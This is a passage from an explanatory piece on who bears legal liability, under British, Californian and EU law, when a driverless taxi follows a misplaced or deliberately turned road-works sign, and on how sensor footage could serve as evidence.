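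"Dangerous" here means a danger of injury or of serious damage to property. Tricking a taxi into stopping in a motorway lane would probably qualify, but tricking it into staying at the kerb on a quiet street might not. In Denver, prosecutors at first declined to treat the egging and trapping of Waymo cars as a crime because they saw no damage. The British offence requires danger, but not actual damage.

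Section 65 of the New Roads and Street Works Act 1991 makes it an offence to take down, alter or remove signs at street works without lawful authority or excuse, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove obvious danger. California's Vehicle Code forbids defacing official traffic signs or attaching things to them. It also prohibits imitation signs in view of a road, which could apply to a stop sign shown on a billboard.

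### Who answers for the misplaced sign

The three views give different results for the taxi that followed the arrow towards the road crew.

| Why the sign pointed the wrong way | If operators must cope | If authorities must keep roads fit | If interferers must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew set it up wrongly | Operator | Contractor or road authority | Nobody, because the crew had authority to place it |
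| A passing lorry knocked it round | Operator | Contractor, if it should have checked sooner | Nobody, because nobody meant to move it |
| Someone turned it on purpose | Operator | Contractor, if it should have checked sooner | The person who turned it, if the police find them |

The first column applies if a competent driver would have seen the crew and ignored the arrow. If the sign had stood a hundred metres further along the street, with the crew and lorry out of sight beyond a bend, careful people might have followed the arrow too, and the operator would have a much better defence.

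Only the operator's duty applies in the same way to all three causes, and only the operator can stop the taxi once the sign is wrong. But if the operator always pays and can never recover the money, contractors have less reason to check their signs.

British law separates compensation from blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim against anyone else responsible, such as a contractor or someone who turned a road sign. Similarly, under the EU's product liability directive, a third party's part in an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim.

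Recovering the money requires evidence of who moved the sign and when. California requires driverless cars to record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and this data must be kept for three years. The recording would show which way the arrow pointed, but probably not how it got that way. Footage from taxis that passed earlier could be more useful. If one taxi recorded the sign pointing left at 1:10 a.m. and the next recorded it pointing right at 1:14, investigators would know that it changed within those four minutes.

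The company could use the same footage to warn the contractor in time to prevent the crash. California's mapping rule requires companies to have a process for keeping their own maps current, but it does not mention telling the road authority about a misplaced sign. Even if one company's taxi recognises the mistake and drives past safely, the arrow may still be pointing at the crew when another company's car arrives.
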